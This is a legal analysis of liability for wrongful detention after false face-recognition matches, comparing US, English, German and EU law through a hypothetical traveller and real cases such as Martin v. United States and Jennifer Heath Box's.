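Officers may be liable if they ignore contrary evidence in front of them. In Florida, a judge refused immunity to deputies who jailed Jennifer Heath Box for three days after mistaking her for another woman. Institute for Justice's *Victory* (2025), an announcement that welcomed the ruling, describes the evidence they overlooked as obvious. The Detroit officer's position was better partly because she wasn't immediately aware of such evidence. If courts blame officers only for what they know, an officer who makes few enquiries may be safer from a lawsuit than one who makes many, even though a wrongly matched person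 needs officers to make those enquiries.

### Rules that require other evidence

Detroit changed its rules after the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom it paid $300,000 in 2024. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that its police no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result or a photo line-up that came from one. The rule on line-ups matters more, because without it an officer could show the lookalike to a witness and count the identification as a second piece of evidence. Under the new rules, the identification of Woodruff wouldn't have been enough for an arrest.

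A written rule helps only if officers follow it. According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police department already treated face recognition matches as leads that couldn't establish identity. New Jersey may go further and put limits into law. ID Tech reports that a legislative committee there has advanced a bill to restrict the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

Immigration agencies have some similar rules, but these are narrower or less certain. DHS's 2023 directive and the Home Office's current policy both rule out enforcement based solely on a match, though the directive may no longer apply. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* requires ICE to keep a policy against finding probable cause solely because someone was born abroad and has no record in its databases. That policy would have protected Gonzalez, but it would not protect someone a search has linked to another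 person's record.

These rules don't appear to include an equivalent of Detroit's restriction on line-ups, so an officer who looks at the matched photograph and agrees with the software could argue that the decision no longer rests solely on the match. The *Gonzalez* reviewers can't close this gap for people whom agents scan in the street, because the reviewers examine detainers, and an agent who makes an arrest on the spot doesn't need one.

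## Who is liable: the officer, the agency or the state

Whether an officer's honest mistake defeats a claim for wrongful detention depends on the country. In England, the Home Office can owe damages even if its officer was not at fault. In the United States, an honest and reasonable mistake often defeats the claim, and sometimes a careless one does too.

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. Sam, a citizen, flies home, and software at the airport matches his face to the record of a foreigner with a deportation order. An officer compares the two photographs, honestly concludes that they show the same man, and decides that Sam's passport is forged. Sam asks the agency to compare his fingerprints with the other man's. Nobody does so until the tenth day of his detention, when the prints turn out to be different and the agency releases him.

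### Suing a federal officer in the United States

Sam can't sue the officer for an ordinary civil wrong such as false imprisonment, because federal law makes the government the defendant when its employees commit one in the course of their work. He could still claim that the officer violated his constitutional rights, but Congress has never passed a general law that lets people seek damages from federal officers for such violations.

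In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man sue federal drug agents for damages after they searched his home and arrested him without a warrant, although no statute provided for such a claim. It allowed two more kinds of claim by 1980 and has refused every extension since. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper near the Canadian border alleged that a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground while checking on a guest. The court ruled that judges should refuse a new kind of claim if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to create it. It refused the innkeeper's claim because border security is a matter for the other branches of government and because the Border Patrol already had an internal complaints procedure, even though he couldn't get compensation through it.

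Both reasons apply to an immigration officer at an airport, so Sam would probably lose the case without a court considering whether the officer had acted in good faith. The same rule would also protect a dishonest officer.

A few claims do go forward. The Supreme Court of the United States' *Martin v. United States* (2025) describes an FBI raid near Atlanta in October 2017. The team broke into a family's home before dawn, set off a flash-bang grenade and handcuffed a man, then realised it was in the wrong house. The agent in charge, Lawrence Guerra, had visited the right house beforehand, but by his account, his personal GPS device led him to a different street on the day of the raid. The team missed the street sign and the number on the mailbox. Guerra threw the device away not long afterwards.

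In October 2026, a federal appeals court allowed the family's constitutional claim against the agent to proceed (Lupiani, 2026, *Atlanta family can sue FBI agent over wrong-house raid, court rules*). The judges thought a jury could find that he had "failed to engage in reasonable efforts to avoid error" (ABC News, 2026, *Appeals court says family cannot take the government to trial*), even though nobody disputes that Guerra meant to raid the right house. Sam could make a similar argument about the fingerprints. But the raid, like *Bivens* itself, involved a search of a home, and a court would probably see an airport immigration check as something new.

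### Suing the US government

Sam's main claim would be against the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA), which waives the federal government's immunity for some wrongs by its employees. Sam would need to get through four stages:

1. **The time limit.** He must send the agency a written claim within two years. He can sue if the agency rejects it or fails to decide within six months, and after a written rejection he has six months to sue.
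2. **The type of wrong.** The FTCA bars most claims for deliberate wrongs, including false imprisonment. Congress made an exception in 1974 for six wrongs when "investigative or law enforcement officers" commit them, and false imprisonment is one of the six.
3. **Discretion.** He can't claim over an official's exercise of a "discretionary function", even if the official abused that discretion.
4. **State law.** He must show that a private person would be liable in similar circumstances under the law of the state where it happened.

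Ten days in detention would leave Sam plenty of time to meet the first deadline, which is two years. Davino Watson missed it because the two years started and ended while ICE was detaining him.

At the second stage, the officer's sign-off helps Sam because it shows that a law enforcement officer decided to detain him, which brings his claim within the exception. If the software had locked a gate without anyone making a decision, the government could argue that no law enforcement officer had imprisoned him. It might make the same argument if the only person to blame were a data clerk with no power to search or arrest anyone.

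#### When a mistake counts as discretion

The sign-off may hurt Sam at the third stage, because the more the agency relies on an officer's judgement, the more that judgement looks like discretion. Courts ask whether the official had a choice and whether it was the kind of choice the exception exists to protect, which generally means one involving public policy.

Sam can win on the first question if a rule left the officer no choice. For example, the exception wouldn't apply if the agency required officers to compare fingerprints before detaining anyone because of a face match. If the agency only told officers to satisfy themselves that the match was right, the government could argue that the officer chose how to do that. An agency that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has some reason to keep its instructions vague, although specific instructions would protect travellers better.

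On the second question, Sam could argue that comparing two faces requires judgement but doesn't involve policy. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court gave the example of an official who drives a car on government business. Driving involves constant choices, but a careless driver isn't making policy, and arguably an officer who carelessly compares photographs isn't either. The government would probably reply that officers must balance security against delay when they decide how much to investigate.

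Some courts hold that the exception never protects careless or unconstitutional police work, while others apply it much more broadly. Prison Legal News' *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Immunity of Federal Prison Guards Under FTCA* describes how the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia applied it even to conduct that violates the Constitution, although eight other courts had decided the opposite. Sam might therefore have a weaker claim if he landed in Miami than in Boston, even on the same facts.

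In *Disarming the Discretionary Function Exception*, Harvey (2026) argues that courts now presume the exception covers most police conduct rationally related to public safety, and leave the claimant to prove otherwise. He proposes that the government should have to prove the exception applies, and that it shouldn't cover officials who carry out policy without making it. Under this test, Sam's claim would very probably reach the fourth stage, since an officer at an airport desk doesn't make agency policy.

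#### What changed after *Martin*

The Atlanta family's case shows how important this exception is. The appeals court originally rejected their claims against the government, partly because of a defence that no other appeals court recognised. Under this defence, the government was not liable if its officers' actions had some connection with federal policy and reasonably complied with federal law. The defence would have been very useful to an agency in a case like Sam's, because officers who act on a match are usually trying to carry out federal policy.

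In June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defence. But it also ruled against the family on another point, rejecting the appeals court's view that claims for false arrest and the other five listed wrongs automatically escape the discretionary-function exception. The family argued that Congress had changed the law because of raids on the wrong houses. The court accepted that the legislative history suggested this but held that the wording of the law had to prevail. It sent the case back without deciding whether the exception covered the raid.

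The American Constitution Society (2025) complained that the court had "gently nudge[d]" the appeals court when it should have given clear directions. The criticism now looks justified. In an October 2026 ruling, the appeals court allowed the claim against Guerra but held that the exception protected the government. It considered itself bound by its own earlier decisions, though the judges wrote separately to encourage the full court to reconsider them. The family's lawyer plans to ask the full court to do so.

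Nine years after the raid, the family can for now pursue a claim against the agent who made the mistake but not against the government that employed him. Congress intended the reverse for most claims. This isn't clearly good for the family, since an agent may have much less money than the US Treasury.

#### Does good faith matter?

If Sam reaches the fourth stage, the answer depends on the state. In most states, probable cause excuses a detention, but an officer's honesty alone doesn't. The government would argue that the match and the officer's own comparison together gave probable cause. Sam would reply that the comparison added little to the match and that his passport was evidence against it.

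Even if the officer had probable cause on the first day, that doesn't necessarily justify the other nine days of detention. Sam's strongest evidence might be that he asked for a fingerprint comparison and that it took only minutes once someone did it. But the government could treat the delay as one more discretionary choice, about how to use its staff, which would send the claim back to the third stage.

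### Local police and jailers

Suppose a sheriff's deputy in Florida, rather than a federal officer, accepts the match and keeps Sam in the county jail. A federal law known as section 1983 lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights, so Sam doesn't need *Bivens*. His main obstacle is qualified immunity, which protects an official from damages unless the official violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. Sam would generally need earlier court decisions on facts similar enough to give the deputy fair warning, and there may be none if the software is new.

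Honesty alone isn't enough for this defence. Courts ask what a reasonable officer would have understood, so a deputy who sincerely believed something absurd could still be liable. But honest and reasonable mistakes usually protect the officer twice, because they may mean that there was no violation in the first place. Two old Supreme Court cases about mistaken identity make this clear:

- In *Hill v. California* (1971), police with probable cause to arrest one man found another in his flat and arrested him instead. The arrest was lawful because they had reasonably believed he was the man they wanted.
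- In *Baker v. McCollan* (1979), a man had used his brother's name when police arrested him, so a warrant went out for the brother. A sheriff's office held the brother for several days before comparing him with a photograph of the wanted man. The court found no constitutional violation. It wrote that "The Constitution does not guarantee that only the guilty will be arrested."

The second case is a serious problem for Sam, since he too is innocent and the agency took days to compare the evidence. However, the court suggested that a detention could become unconstitutional after enough time if jailers kept ignoring a prisoner's protests. Ten days is much longer than the detention in that case, but the court drew no exact line.

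#### Jennifer Heath Box

The case of Jennifer Heath Box, whom Florida deputies jailed for three days, shows what can overcome the defence. It also began with a border check. Newsday reports that CBP screened the passengers on her cruise, matched her to a warrant from Texas and stopped her when she scanned her ID to leave the ship. CBP officers then called the sheriff's deputies, who arrested her.

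The warrant was for a woman named Jennifer Delcarmen Heath, who was 23 years younger and five inches shorter than Heath Box. She also had a different eye colour, skin tone, social security number and address, according to the Institute for Justice, which represents Heath Box. But the photograph with the warrant was of Heath Box, so the deputies needed to read the rest of the page to discover the mistake.

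Judge Melissa Damian refused the deputies qualified immunity in September 2025 because several earlier decisions had given them fair warning. She noted that they "had plenty of time to figure out their mistake". Reason's *Florida Deputies Jailed Her for 3 Days* (2025) reports that the sheriff's office had identified the woman as a fugitive six days before the arrest, when she left on the cruise. Sam's case is stronger in that he spent more than three times as long in custody, but weaker because his officer could explain the contradiction with a forged-passport theory, whereas nothing could explain how a woman had aged 23 years.

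#### The sheriff's office

Sam could also sue the sheriff's office, which has no qualified immunity. It isn't liable merely because it employed the deputy, so he would have to show that its own policy or custom caused the violation. Peter Sean Brown was able to show this because the jail admitted that it enforced every detainer. An office that detained everyone the software matched would be open to a similar claim, and its deputies' good faith wouldn't be a defense.

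Repeated mistakes can also be evidence of a custom. The Miami Herald reports that Heath Box's complaint lists two earlier arrests of the wrong person by the same office. In 2010, deputies arrested a woman on someone else's warrant as she left a cruise ship with her baby. Box argues that fingerprint checks during booking would have prevented all three arrests.

Even when local officers lose a lawsuit, they rarely pay. Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against the police. Qualified immunity therefore mostly protects public budgets, although its supporters also want to spare officers the lawsuit itself.

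### Challenging a policy instead of an officer

A lawsuit can also seek to change what officers do, in which case their good faith matters much less. Leonardo Garcia Venegas, a US citizen, is suing DHS after immigration officers detained him three times, though not because of a false match. Alabama issues driving licences that meet the federal REAL ID standard only to citizens and people with legal status. Garcia Venegas had one, but he says officers told him it was or could be fake.

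His complaint alleges three policies for building sites: entering without a warrant, detaining workers who look as if they might be undocumented, and continuing to hold them after they show evidence of legal status. The government denies having any of these policies and gives a very different account of the first detention. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Alabama's *Leonardo Garcia Venegas v. Tom Homan et al* (2026) records a DHS official's declaration that agents learn to end an encounter once they have verified someone's citizenship. The official also stated that officers can use fingerprints and facial recognition to identify people when the equipment is available.

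On 2 September 2026, Judge Jeffrey Beaverstock refused to dismiss Garcia Venegas's lawsuit, according to *US Citizen and Construction Worker Wins First Round in His Lawsuit* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, which represents him. The organisation adds that a DHS official testified in May that agents don't treat a REAL ID as reliable proof of legal presence. Lawrence (2026) reports in *JUST IN* that the claims are under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge federal agencies' decisions, and that the ruling lets Garcia Venegas demand DHS records and question officers under oath. This could help other people too, because a wrongly detained person usually can't find out what an agency tells its officers.

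On 21 September, Beaverstock went further and temporarily blocked the three alleged policies. The government had said that it had no information about the second detention but that the agents must have had reasonable suspicion, given their training and experience. Beaverstock wrote that he was "simply not inclined to take the Government's word for it" (Latchem, 2026, *Trump Judge Shreds DHS Excuse for Arresting U.S. Citizen*). An agency that defends a match by citing an officer's experience could face the same reply if nobody recorded the officer's reasons.

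This kind of lawsuit wouldn't pay Sam anything for the ten days. He would also have to show a real and immediate threat that the agency would detain him again, since a past wrong isn't enough for a court order against future detentions. Garcia Venegas had been detained twice in three weeks when he sued, and he still works on the same kind of site, while Sam had only gone on holiday once. Sam's case would be much stronger if the false match stays in the database and gets him stopped every time he travels.

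### England and Wales

Under English law, Sam has to prove only that officials detained him. The Home Office then has to prove that it had legal authority to detain him. If it can't, it is liable for false imprisonment, even if its officer was careful and honest.

The leading case is *R v Governor of Brockhill Prison, ex parte Evans (No 2)* (2000). A prison governor calculated Michelle Evans's release date using the method the courts had approved. The courts then decided that this method was wrong, which meant she had spent 59 days too long in prison. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the detention was unlawful and upheld an award of £5,000. Following the courts' own instructions gave the governor no defence, so an officer who trusted a computer can't rely on good faith alone.

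#### When reasonable suspicion is enough

The officer's state of mind matters if the power to detain depends on it. Two powers in the Immigration Act 1971 lead to very different results for Sam.

One power lets the Home Office detain a person who is subject to a deportation order until it removes them. There is no such order against Sam, and the officer's mistaken belief that there was one doesn't change that. On the wording of the Act, all ten days of detention would therefore be unlawful.

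The other power lets immigration officers detain someone if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the person is liable to removal, for example because they entered the country illegally. A reasonable suspicion can be wrong, so if the match and Sam's answers gave the officer reasonable grounds, Sam's detention could be lawful at first even though he is a citizen. Police powers of arrest work in much the same way.

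The suspicion has to be the officer's own. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), the House of Lords held that an officer can rely on information from others, but that an order from a superior isn't enough by itself. By analogy, an alert that explains who the person is thought to be and why might support a reasonable suspicion, while a screen showing only an instruction to detain Sam probably wouldn't. An officer who approves a match without forming a suspicion therefore leaves the Home Office in England more exposed to liability than one who considers it carefully.

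A suspicion that was reasonable at first may no longer be reasonable once there is new evidence. Detention for removal is also lawful only while officials act with reasonable diligence. Suppose the officer had reasonable grounds on the first day, but the Home Office could have compared the fingerprints by the end of the second. Sam could argue that the last eight days were unlawful, and the Home Office would have to explain why it waited until day ten to do a check that took minutes.

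#### How much Sam would get

A person who wins a claim for unlawful detention may receive little money. In *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the Home Office had used a secret policy, which contradicted its published one, to detain foreign prisoners after they finished their sentences. The Supreme Court ruled that this was false imprisonment, but awarded only £1 in nominal damages to each of the two men who had sued, because they would have been detained even under the published policy.

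A more ordinary example is *Parker v Chief Constable of Essex Police* (2018), brought by the entertainer known as Michael Barrymore. The officer who was meant to arrest him was stuck in traffic, so a colleague arrested him without knowing enough about the case to form a reasonable suspicion. The arrest was unlawful, but the Court of Appeal allowed only nominal damages because the first officer could and would have arrested him lawfully.

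This rule could hurt Sam if his officer merely followed the alert. The Home Office could admit that the sign-off was worthless and then argue that a properly informed officer would have lawfully detained him on the same evidence. Sam would answer that a proper check would have cleared him, and the fingerprints show what the Home Office would have discovered.

The Home Office regularly pays compensation for unlawful immigration detention. Its 2020–21 accounts recorded about £9.3 million in 330 cases, up from about £7 million in 272 cases the year before. The 2020–21 average was roughly £28,000 per case. These totals cover every kind of unlawful detention, including cases that lasted for months, so they are a poor guide to the compensation due for ten days' detention or to the number of cases that involved mistaken identity.

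Sam would have six years to sue, compared with two under the FTCA. He would normally sue the Home Office rather than the officer, because employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit at work. If the police arrested him, he would sue the chief constable.

### Europe

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights limits when states can detain people, and Article 5(5) gives anyone detained in breach of those limits "an enforceable right to compensation". The Convention binds Britain and all EU countries. Sam would have to show that his detention breached Article 5, but not that any particular officer was at fault.

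Good faith is only one of the conditions for lawful detention under the Convention. In *Saadi v United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that immigration detention must be in good faith, closely connected to its purpose, in suitable conditions and no longer than that purpose reasonably requires. It must also comply with national law. Sam's ten days in detention could therefore still be unlawful even if the officer acted honestly. However, if national law allowed detention on reasonable suspicion and officials checked the match promptly, there might be no breach, and he would have no right to compensation under Article 5(5).

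Sam would have to go through his own country's courts before applying to the European Court of Human Rights. That court awarded Khaled El-Masri €60,000 almost nine years after his arrest, and most people would be far better off with a national court that applies the same rule.

#### The two claims in Germany

Germany shows why the choice of claim matters. When a German official breaches a duty, the Civil Code and the constitution together make the state liable in the official's place. But Sam would have to prove that the official acted deliberately or negligently, so this claim would fail if a careful officer made a mistake. It could also fail if Sam had carelessly not used a legal remedy that would have ended the detention, which is harsh on a prisoner without a lawyer.

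Article 5(5) avoids these problems. In 1966, the German Federal Court of Justice held that people can rely on it directly in German courts and don't need to prove fault. If Sam's detention was unlawful, the state would have to compensate him even for a mistake that anybody might have made.

Under German law, a judge could also have released him earlier. The police can't hold anyone on their own authority past the end of the day after the arrest, so a judge would have had to approve most of the ten days, though perhaps after seeing only the same two photographs.

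#### Damages under data protection law

The GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules. Sam would need to prove a breach, some harm and a causal link between them. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that a breach alone isn't enough, but that the harm doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Ten days in detention would clearly count as harm.

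Good faith gives the agency little protection. Later in 2023, in *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein*, the CJEU held that the organisation responsible for the data is presumed to be at fault unless it proves otherwise. In a 2024 case against the German company juris, the court added that an organisation can't avoid liability just because an employee ignored instructions. An agency would therefore still be responsible if it had told its officers to check every match and one of them didn't.

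Sam would have difficulty proving the breach, because a false match can happen even if the agency follows every rule. He could argue that linking him to another man's record made the agency's data about him inaccurate. He could also argue that the officer's check was so superficial that the software had made the decision, in breach of Article 22, but this argument would fail if the officer had checked carefully. If the agency was investigating a crime, he would have to use the Law Enforcement Directive instead. It provides its own right to compensation, but there is far less case law on who must prove fault.

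People can also claim damages from a state that breaks EU law, under a principle the CJEU established in *Francovich* (1991). The breach must be sufficiently serious, and courts consider whether it was deliberate and whether any mistake of law was excusable. Good faith therefore matters more here than in a claim under Article 5(5), so Sam would probably use a *Francovich* claim only as a fallback.

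### How the claims compare

The table applies to Sam's case and assumes that the officer made an honest mistake.

| Claim | Who pays | What Sam must prove | Does the sign-off help or hurt him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: constitutional claim against a federal officer | The officer, unless the agency chooses to cover it | A claim that courts still allow, and breach of a clearly established right | Helps him name a defendant, but the claim will probably fail anyway |
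| US: Federal Tort Claims Act | The federal government | False imprisonment under state law, with no protected discretion | Both: it supplies the officer's act that the law requires, but may count as discretion |
| US: claim against a local officer | Usually the officer's employer | Breach of a clearly established right | Hurts if the check was reasonable; helps if the officer ignored obvious differences |
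| US: claim against a local agency | The agency | A policy or custom that caused the breach | Helps if officers accept every match as a matter of policy |
| England and Wales: false imprisonment | The Home Office or chief constable | Only the detention; the defendant must prove legal authority | Hurts if the power requires only reasonable suspicion; otherwise makes little difference |
| Germany: breach of official duty | The state | A deliberate or negligent breach | Hurts if the officer checked carefully |
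| Germany: Article 5(5) of the Convention | The state | Unlawful detention, without fault | Makes little difference, unless a reasonable suspicion made the detention lawful |
| EU: data protection damages | The organisation responsible for the data | A breach, harm and a causal link | Hurts if the check was real; helps if it was a formality |

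## Liability of software suppliers and database owners

The software supplier and the database owner may also have contributed to Sam's detention, but an officer's decision came between their work and his arrest. Both can use that decision as a defence, and very few claimants have tested that defence in court.

### Did the match cause the detention?

A supplier whose software wrongly matched Sam would argue roughly as follows:

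1. The software returned a candidate, which the contract and the manual call a lead.
2. The manual told officers to verify a lead before acting on it.
3. The officer was free to reject the candidate and chose to detain Sam.
4. The officer's choice therefore caused the detention.

Sam can easily show that he would have walked out of the airport if the software hadn't matched him. But every event has many causes, so courts also ask whether the link between the wrong and the harm is close enough. Another person's free and informed decision can break that link.

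In the English case *Davidson v Chief Constable of North Wales* (1994), a store detective mistakenly reported two customers for stealing a cassette, and the police arrested them. The Court of Appeal held that the store detective had not falsely imprisoned them, because she had only given information and the police had used their own judgement. A software supplier or database owner could similarly argue that it only provided information and that border officers made the decision to detain.

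*Martin v Watson* (1995) suggests a limit to the protection a supplier gets from an officer's final decision. A woman falsely accused a neighbour of indecent exposure, and the House of Lords treated her as the person behind the prosecution because only she knew the facts and the police had no real way to judge for themselves. She had lied, so the case doesn't directly cover a software error. But a court could still ask whether the officer had any real means of checking the match, which the agent in Oregon, for example, received without a score.

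Sam would reply that an officer who acts on a match is doing what the supplier expected. American courts generally hold that a later act doesn't break the causal link if the earlier conduct was careless because it risked that act. Suppliers know that some matches will be wrong, and the experiments on face matching show that people accept a fair share of the wrong ones. Sam could go further and argue that the supplier intended officers to rely on its matches, since no agency would buy the software without planning to use its results.

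This reply is persuasive if the match was to a lookalike who would fool a careful officer. It is much weaker if the officer ignored something obvious, as the Florida deputies did when they overlooked an age difference of 23 years. The supplier is therefore most exposed to liability when the officer was careful, which is also when the officer is hardest to sue. In theory, Sam can hold someone liable in either case, but to succeed against the supplier he must also show that it did something wrong. One false match doesn't prove that, because no useful threshold prevents them all. He would need evidence such as a false claim about accuracy or a default threshold far too loose for the size of the database.

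### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from a defective product even if they took every care. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

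Some of its provisions answer the supplier's argument quite directly:

- If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's part doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The officer would be such a third party.
- A contract can't limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person. A clause that makes the agency responsible for verifying matches therefore doesn't bind Sam.
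- Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product.

The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explain that foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes by a user who isn't concentrating, and that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A line in the manual telling officers to check the match would therefore not be enough to protect the supplier. A wrongly detained person would still have to show that the defect caused the damage, and the officer's decision could matter there.

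However, the directive compensates only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It doesn't cover loss of liberty, and member states can't add it. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so if the detention made Sam ill, he could claim for his treatment and the earnings he lost through the illness. He probably couldn't claim wages he lost only because he was detained. The recitals also rule out claims based on a privacy infringement or discrimination alone. These limits on damage suit ordinary products, but they exclude the most obvious harm that an identification system can do. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 has the same gap.

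If Sam did become ill, he would have to prove that the software was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The existence of a better product doesn't prove this. Once Sam has made a plausible case, the directive lets a court order the supplier to disclose evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the supplier refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, Sam only has to show that a defect was likely for the court to presume one. The supplier can try to rebut either presumption.

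The directive treats software, but not information, as a product, so it does not cover a wrong record, though it might cover a search function that confuses two people's records, like the one in Ahmad A.'s case. If a company sold a similar system now, a death like his would at least count as damage under the directive.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Sam could also sue the supplier for negligence under national law, which the new directive leaves in place. In Germany this might suit him better, because the Civil Code protects liberty, alongside life, health and property, against negligent harm. But he would have to prove that the supplier was at fault and that this fault led to the match, and the supplier holds the evidence.

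In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presume a breach of the duty of care if the provider or user refused. If a claimant showed that there was a relevant fault and that it had probably influenced the software's output, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused the output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output led to the damage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so that October.

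Sam lost less through this than it might seem, because an officer's sign-off would have taken most border matches outside the proposed directive. According to its recitals, there was no need to cover cases in which an AI system only gives information or advice and a person assesses it before acting. The Commission reasoned that the damage can then be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than it would be without AI. This reasoning works for a claim against the officer but is unconvincing for a claim against the supplier, since Sam would still need to find out why the software matched two different faces. His best argument for coverage might have been that an officer who accepts every match doesn't assess the system's advice.

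### What the AI Act requires of suppliers and agencies

The AI Act gives different duties to suppliers ("providers") and agencies ("deployers"), which could help a court decide who was at fault for a wrong match.

| Subject | Supplier | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, test accuracy, document the system | Assess the effect on people's fundamental rights |
| Instructions | State the system's accuracy and known limits | Follow the instructions |
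| Oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign competent people to do so |
| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Problems in use | Monitor performance and report serious incidents | Monitor the system and inform the supplier |

If the software is unreliable with blurred photographs and the supplier never mentioned this, the supplier is probably at fault. The agency is probably at fault if it used blurred photographs even though the instructions ruled them out. An agency can also take on the supplier's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it.

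The AI Act doesn't give Sam a right to compensation, and if a regulator fines the supplier, he receives none of the money. A breach of the Act could help him indirectly, because under the Product Liability Directive courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The directive's recitals include the example of a product that lacks the logging the law requires. But the Act's duties for border systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

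### The American contractor defence

Suppliers to the US government have a further defence, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned in the aircraft. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure, and a jury awarded him $725,000 from the manufacturer. The Supreme Court held that federal law blocks such claims about a design if:

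- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court wanted to protect the government's design choices. The discretionary-function exception already stops people from suing the government over those choices, and if they could sue the manufacturer instead, the manufacturer would pass the cost on to the government through higher prices.

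For face recognition, the defence therefore depends on who chose the feature that caused the harm. If ICE specified a loose threshold and the supplier warned it about false matches, the supplier would have a good defence. The supplier could also use the warning to argue that the officer caused the detention. If ICE bought a standard product, the defence would generally fail. The court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number and so hasn't really chosen which way the hatch opens. Courts disagree about whether the defence covers anything except military equipment. The defence protects federal choices, so it shouldn't help a company that sells to a county sheriff.

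In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court kept the defence narrow in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), by six votes to three. A suicide bomber who worked for a military contractor's subcontractor had badly injured a soldier at an American base in Afghanistan, and the Army mainly blamed the contractor's poor supervision. The court let the soldier's claim proceed because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the contractor's conduct. It added that contractors don't share the government's immunity merely because they work for it.

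The ruling could matter for the contractor's analysts who reviewed database results for ICE's southern California office. An analyst who did exactly what ICE asked might well have a defence. If the analyst skipped a check that ICE required, the contractor would find it much harder to claim a defence, even if the government were immune.

### Few people sue the supplier

People arrested after a false face match usually sue the police, but Nijeer Parks, whom police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, accused of shoplifting in 2019, also sued Idemia, the maker of the software, according to Atlanta Black Star. The defendants asked the court to decide the case without a trial, according to Biometric Update's *ACLU wants trial to prove police agency was wrong in biometrics-based arrest*. The ACLU opposed this in January 2024, but its brief, as described in the ACLU's *Parks v. McCormac*, concerns the police's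 reliance on unreliable technology, not the supplier's liability. No court appears to have held Idemia or any other face recognition supplier liable for a wrongful detention.

Other claimants have sued public officials or cities. Fortune (2023) reports that Randal Quran Reid sued a Louisiana sheriff and a detective. *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest* (International Business Times UK) reports that Jason Killinger, a truck driver arrested after a casino's system returned a "100% match", is suing the city of Reno.

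Plaintiffs have good legal reasons to sue the police rather than the software company. Section 1983 covers people who act with state authority, so it fits a detective much better than a software company. Claims against the company would usually rely on state product liability law, which, like EU product liability law, mainly covers physical injury and property damage. They might also require expert evidence about the algorithm, whereas a claim against the police may need only evidence of what an officer ignored.

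Robert Dillon's lawsuit in Florida, which is at an early stage, could test the liability of a database owner. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) lists the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office among the defendants. That office maintains the face database that the Jacksonville sheriff's office searches, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026).

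If the incorrect record belongs to a federal agency, the Privacy Act of 1974 sometimes lets citizens and permanent residents sue. They must show that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully, and in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) the Supreme Court limited damages to financial losses. Someone wrongly detained for ten days might recover lost wages but nothing for the detention itself. Agencies can exempt law enforcement databases from the Act's accuracy rule, as the Justice Department did in 2003 for the FBI's main database of wanted people.

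### One country's record, another country's arrest

Suppose that country A enters an alert for a wanted man in the Schengen Information System, a database shared by European countries, but attaches Sam's fingerprints to it. Border guards in country B check Sam's prints, find the alert and detain him. Under the system's rules, country A is responsible for the accuracy of its alert, and only country A can correct it. If country B has evidence of a mistake, it must tell country A within two working days.

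A person harmed by a state's unlawful data processing, or by another breach of the regulation, can claim compensation from that state under Article 58 of Regulation 2018/1861, for border checks, or Article 72 of Regulation 2018/1862, for police cooperation. The state escapes liability to the extent that it proves it wasn't responsible for the event that caused the damage. Article 46 of the two interoperability regulations of 2019, which connect the EU's border and police databases, has a very similar rule. It also covers breaches by EU agencies such as Europol, which supports national police forces, and eu-LISA, which runs the databases.

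| Error | Country A, which entered the alert | Country B, which detained Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Sam's prints are in another man's alert | Probably liable for inaccurate data | May escape liability, unless it ignored evidence of the mistake |
| The alert is correct, but a search falsely matches Sam to it | Probably not responsible | Liable if its processing was unlawful |
| An alert about Sam should have been deleted | Probably liable | May escape liability, unless it knew or should have known |

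A careful check by country B's officer could therefore make country A liable to pay instead. Sam might still have a claim against country B for unlawful detention under Article 5(5) of the Convention, which doesn't depend on these regulations.

The previous rules, from 2006, were simpler for the person detained. Sam could have sued the country that used the alert, which could then have recovered the money from the country that entered it. The current articles don't repeat that arrangement, although one country can still claim compensation from another. Sam can bring his case in any member state if it concerns an alert relating to him, and the others must enforce the final judgment. But after a false match the alert relates to somebody else, so a court would have to read this right broadly for him to benefit.

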